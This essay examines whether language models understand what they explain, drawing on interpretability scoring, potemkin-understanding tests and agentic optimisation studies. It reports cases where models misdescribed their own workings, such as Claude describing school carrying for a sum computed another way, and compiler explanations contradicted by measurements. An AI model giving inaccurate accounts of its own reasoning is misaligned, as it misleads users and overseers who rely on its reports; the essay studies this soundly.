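Newton could show how gravity accounts for the planets' motions, but he couldn't say why bodies attract each other. He wrote in 1713 that he hadn't been able to discover the cause of gravity and wouldn't invent one. If explainers also had to explain the facts they relied on, Newton would have explained nothing about the planets. Einstein would have failed too, because he explained gravity by the curvature of space and time but couldn't say why matter curves them. This requirement is too strong, since everyone's explanations stop somewhere.

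The requirement that an explainer grasp why the explanation holds is easy to confuse with the more reasonable requirement that the explainer see how the result follows. On Wei's analysis, understanding why Kepler's law holds takes a further explanation of why gravity explains it. The derivation supplies that without explaining gravity itself. A language model that can derive Kepler's law but can't explain gravity is no worse off than Newton, and we should make the same allowance for machines as we do for him. The harder questions are whether the model sees how the law follows and whether that should matter to anyone reading the derivation.

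### One language model describing another network's parts

Sparse autoencoders can find millions of features in a large language model, too many for people to label, so researchers use another language model to label them. This "explainer" receives text on which a feature was most active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of bridges".

A further model, the scorer, then reads the description and predicts where the feature will be active in other text. This is forward simulation with a machine in place of the person. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a version in which the scorer rates every token, which is a word or part of a word, from 1 to 10. If *a* is the feature's real activity on a token and *b* is the predicted activity, the score is the correlation

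*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √[ Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)² ],

where *ā* and *b̄* are averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. In a cheaper test called "fuzzing", the scorer sees text with some tokens marked and answers yes or no to whether the marked tokens fit the description.

A high score does not necessarily mean that the description is good. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found that a simple rule can do very well without the description. He examined 1,001 fuzzing runs, almost all from early 2025, that the website Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. To make examples of an active feature, the site cuts out 17 tokens around the point of greatest activity, so the ninth token is nearly always the one that matters. Chen's rule answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It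 scored 97.9%, averaging its accuracy on genuine and false examples, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 83.8%.

The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks on the false examples were in random places instead, the rule would score 88.0% and beat the language models on only slightly more than half of the runs. He also found no sign that the language models were using the trick. In the few examples where the ninth token pointed to the wrong answer, they rarely chose that answer. Still, a researcher who sees a score of 90% can't tell whether the score is due to the description.

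OpenAI's older benchmark has a similar weakness, because its files list the passages with the most activity first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five passages and nowhere else had a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 reading the descriptions. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also reports that choices in the scoring setup dominate the variation in scores.

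Chen's remedy is to compare each score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score for a different feature's description. On ordinary text cut at random places, one commercial scorer's predictions had an average correlation with feature activity of 0.331 when it used the right descriptions and 0.013 when it used the wrong ones, across 49 features. So the descriptions contain information about the features, but they leave out a lot, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11% of the variation in activity.

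Some explainers do more than summarise examples. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes an explanation of a feature, tests it and refines it. If the agent tests the "bridges" feature on tunnels and ferries, it is ruling out rival explanations, which Khalifa thinks someone who understands should be able to do. By contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes an explainer that is given the feature itself, as a list of numbers in place of a word, and trained to produce a description. Such an explainer might be reliable without being able to give any reason for its answer, as you can recognise a friend's voice without being able to describe it.

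To someone who reads the label "mentions of bridges", this difference matters less than whether the label is right. She can't check the label just by thinking about it, as the pupil can with the proof about odd numbers, so she has to try some sentences on the network or rely on somebody else's test. Even from a correct label, she learns only which text makes the feature active, not how the network detects bridges or what it does next.

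### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes one pathway in the network that estimates the answer is around 92 and another that uses only the final digits to work out that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

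The model's reply correctly explains why 36 and 59 make 95: six and nine are fifteen, so you write down 5 and carry 1, and then three, five and one are nine. A child who had never seen carrying could learn it from this reply and use it on other sums. But the reply is a false account of what happened in the network.

So the same words can help one person understand arithmetic and mislead another who wants to understand the model. In Greco's terms, the child uses the model as a vehicle, and she can check each step herself. For an engineer, the model is the object, and she can't check the model's account of itself by doing the sum. She has to look inside the network, as Anthropic's researchers did.

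People give wrong accounts of themselves too. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the pair on the far right. When asked why, they cited the quality of the stockings. A teacher who adds 36 and 59 in her head by taking 1 from 36 + 60 may explain the sum to her class by carrying, because that's the method they are learning. She may still understand addition. A false account of how you reached an answer shows that you don't understand how you reached it, but you can understand the answer anyway.

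### Correct definitions and wrong uses

Other tests check whether a model can use the explanations it gives. When Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, it correctly answered that alternate lines rhyme. But when completing a poem whose first line ended with "out", it ended the third line with "soft". Asked whether those two words rhyme, it said they don't. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages a Russian minister supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

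"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will say so when you ask what a haiku is. The paper treats understanding a concept as correctly sorting examples of it from everything else. It calls a set of questions a "keystone" if any way a human might sort incorrectly would produce at least one wrong answer. A person who answers them all correctly has therefore understood the concept. But a machine might go wrong in ways no human would, and then it could pass the exam without understanding.

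To test this, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then did the following with it:

| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
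| Edit an example so that it fits or doesn't fit | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for the first task is double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing would score 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* undoes the doubling and points out that it makes the results easy to misread. The rate is also doubled for a second test, in which models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them, and then marked their own answers. The published rate of 0.62 means the marking was wrong or inconsistent 31% of the time.

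In one example from this second test, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, and correctly answered that they are third cousins, but marked its own answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues treat each such disagreement as a misunderstanding in either the answer or the marking. But this disagreement could just be a slip, since many people who know what a third cousin is still lose count of the generations.

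A more serious objection is that the argument depends on how people would do on the same questions. Mancoridis and colleagues answer with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The poem is a good example. But examples don't show how often people who can define "Pareto optimal" misapply it. If many people are like Ruth, who can recite an explanation but not use it, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues did try requiring some correct uses as well as a definition, but the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

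The models they tested are now old, so these figures shouldn't be taken as rates for current models. The newest models in their study didn't improve on everything. GPT-4o contradicted itself about whether its own examples fitted a concept 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the test with cousins.

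*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) also found a gap between stating and using knowledge, in a different kind of test. It compared how well models say what a story character knows with how well they use this to predict or judge what the character does. For example, a model might recognise that a shopper doesn't know her milk has gone off, and still predict that she will complain at the till. The gaps ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. One Llama model was right about what characters knew 99.4% of the time, but about their behaviour only 27.5% of the time. Prompting and similar measures closed part of the gap, which suggests that some models had an ability they weren't using.

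Models can also use a concept they can't state. In *Beyond Prediction* (2026), models learned a concept from examples and sorted new items accurately. When asked to describe the concept, they tended to list nearly all of the items' seven or eight attributes instead of the few that defined it. They resemble the people who could predict which class the AI would choose for a line but described the wrong rule.

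### Faster programs and worse training

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, found both kinds of gap in one model, Claude Opus 4.5, on two practical tasks. In the first, the model tried to make programs run faster by adding instructions for the compiler, the software that turns a program into machine code. In the second, it tried to improve the training of a small image network by changing settings such as the learning rate. In each round, it read measurements, wrote down its diagnosis of the problem, chose a change and saw the result.

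| Job | The change helped | The measurements fitted the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Training a network | 60% | 90% |

With one program, the model's explanation was that its changes would reduce cache misses, which make the processor wait for data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2%, so something else caused the speedup. In the training job, the model correctly identified that a change of training method had made the network unstable. It then limited the size of the gradients, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

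Chacón Sartori suggests the difference comes from what the model could observe. Much of what happens inside a processor is hidden, but people have written down decades of good advice about compilers, and a model can follow that advice without knowing why it works. In training, by contrast, the measurements show fairly directly what is going wrong, but the advice about fixing it is less reliable. He concludes that understanding requires a "basing relation", meaning that the right explanation must be the reason for the right action.

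His results don't quite establish that. He acknowledges that the two jobs differ in other ways, including the number of changes on offer (12 for the programs and 24 for the training). Some explanations may also have fitted the measurements by coincidence. The 72% figure may not be very stable, because the model's average success in the compiler job was 33% when it could see five rounds of its own history and 20% when it could see ten.

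A failed remedy also doesn't necessarily show a lack of understanding, since a doctor can understand why a patient is ill and have no cure. On the knowledge account, and on most of Hills's list, the model could understand why the training went wrong even though it chose a bad fix. The compiler job is the clearer case of missing understanding, because the model was wrong about why its own change worked.

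Chacón Sartori required the model to present its reasoning in the same orderly form every time. A reader who saw only the explanations could not have told the 41% from the 59%.

### Whether language models understand

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, propose to settle whether a system understands a subject by its answers alone. A subject is a set of questions, together with how likely each one is to come up, and a scheme that scores every answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the subject if

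average score ≥ 0.7, and

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ 0.001,

or whatever other limits suit the subject. "I don't know" can score well, for instance on a famous unsolved problem.

Checking for ridiculous answers takes a lot of questions. A system that gives a ridiculous answer to one question in a thousand has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 random questions without giving one. Leyton-Brown and Shoham therefore let explanations replace some of the questions. If half of an exam is multiplication and the system states a correct procedure for multiplying, the examiner can use all her questions on the other half.

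Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge that this assumes the system really used the procedure and will use it every time. When Claude added 36 and 59, it stated the procedure for carrying but had reached 95 another way, so its explanation guaranteed nothing about its next sum. An examiner who wants to ask fewer questions by relying on an explanation therefore needs some evidence about what goes on inside the system, which their approach otherwise does not require.

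Leyton-Brown and Shoham's definition also counts Block's lookup machine as understanding physics, and it would count Searle's Chinese room too. They can accept this, since they hold that a difference with no practical consequences is no difference. In 2024 they judged that language models failed their test on all but the simplest subjects. Newer models might pass on more subjects. That would be a reason to trust their answers, but not yet a reason to think the models aren't looking them up.

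In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) look for the difference inside the model and distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects different appearances of the same thing, as Claude 3 Sonnet does with a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features correctly, for example Michael Jordan with basketball. It has principled understanding if it replaces a collection of memorised facts with a rule, as the small network did when it learned to add using angles.

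The feature for the bridge affects what the model says. When researchers forced it to ten times its usual maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz think findings like this rule out the idea that language models are only something like Block's machine. That seems right, although they accept that models also memorise a good deal and use crude shortcuts.

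A year later, in the paper that describes the sum, Queloz and Beckmann added that a model's understanding needn't be in a single part of the model. By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from "sound circuitry". Sound circuitry consists of internal parts whose connections match the structure of the subject, which the case correctly activates, and which control the output. The two pathways that add 36 and 59 can together count as sound circuitry, though neither could do the sum alone.

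In their best example, the researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under her right ribs, and asked what other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. Tracing showed that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, and that these led to the suggestion. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a problem with the bile ducts. So the model reached its answer through the diagnosis, as a doctor would. If inferences don't have to be conscious, this is close to what Newman's inferential account requires.

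Queloz and Beckmann also suggest that when GPT-4o failed to write the poem, it may have had circuitry for the rhyme scheme that didn't determine what it wrote. Its answers alone can't show whether this happened. They cite work showing that it does happen in another task, matching brackets, where models failed because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. But this shows only that the same explanation is possible for the poem, and the model still didn't produce the poem the user wanted.

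One difficulty with Queloz and Beckmann's definition is that a pocket calculator seems to satisfy it, since its circuits match the structure of arithmetic and control what it displays. They could answer that they want a concept people can use to decide when to trust an AI, and calculators deserve trust. But something can deserve trust without understanding anything, as a doctor's thermometer does. Queloz and Beckmann are right that a doctor with an unusual case needs to know how the model reached its diagnosis and not just its average score, but it doesn't follow that reaching a diagnosis in a reliable way is understanding. Bourget would still ask whether the model has any experience of the connection, and nobody knows how to find out.

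Michael Stuart, a philosopher of science, denies that AI can have pragmatic understanding, which is roughly the ability to put a theory to use. Models do get useful results, as when Claude sped up programs, so his denial requires a stricter standard for using a theory than producing good results. Chacón Sartori's basing relation would be one. By that standard, the model wasn't using its theory about cache misses, because the theory was wrong and the program got faster anyway. But the pre-eclampsia case looks like a counterexample to any general denial of this kind, since the diagnosis there did lead to the suggestion.

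### What the listener needs

A doctor who gets that suggestion can check some of it herself. If the output also includes the explanation that pre-eclampsia can disturb vision because it affects the blood vessels and the brain, she can connect this with what she knows about blood pressure and work out what else to look for. Her understanding then comes from her own grasp of the explanation, so it would be no worse if the model had copied the sentence from a textbook.

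But she can do this only if the explaining facts are true, and a patient who reads the same explanation may have no way to judge them. He has to rely on the source, which can be reliable without grasping why the explanation holds. Stella's pupils learn the truth from her because she sticks to the evidence, and they would learn it just as well if she had memorised the lesson. A fluent explanation is some evidence that a person is reliable, because people who can explain a disease well have usually studied it, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model is. GPT-4's explanations made Hong and Roth's volunteers more confident but hardly more accurate, and Claude's explanations of its compiler changes were mostly wrong. So the patient needs a check that doesn't come from the same model, such as a medical reference or his doctor.

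If the explanation is about the model itself, even the doctor can't judge it from her medical knowledge. A model might generate the explanation that it considered pre-eclampsia when it had only matched some words. To check this, she would need the kind of evidence the researchers got by suppressing the features, or at least a test with altered cases where the two explanations predict different answers.

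She should also be slower to assume that a model can do what its explanation suggests. A colleague who explains pre-eclampsia well can probably recognise it too. But a model's good score on definitions doesn't show that it can recognise cases, so she needs to have seen it tested on them.

People can still learn from an explainer that can't use its own explanation. Someone who had never heard of an ABAB rhyme scheme could learn what it is from GPT-4o's definition, read the poem GPT-4o wrote, and see that the poem doesn't follow it.
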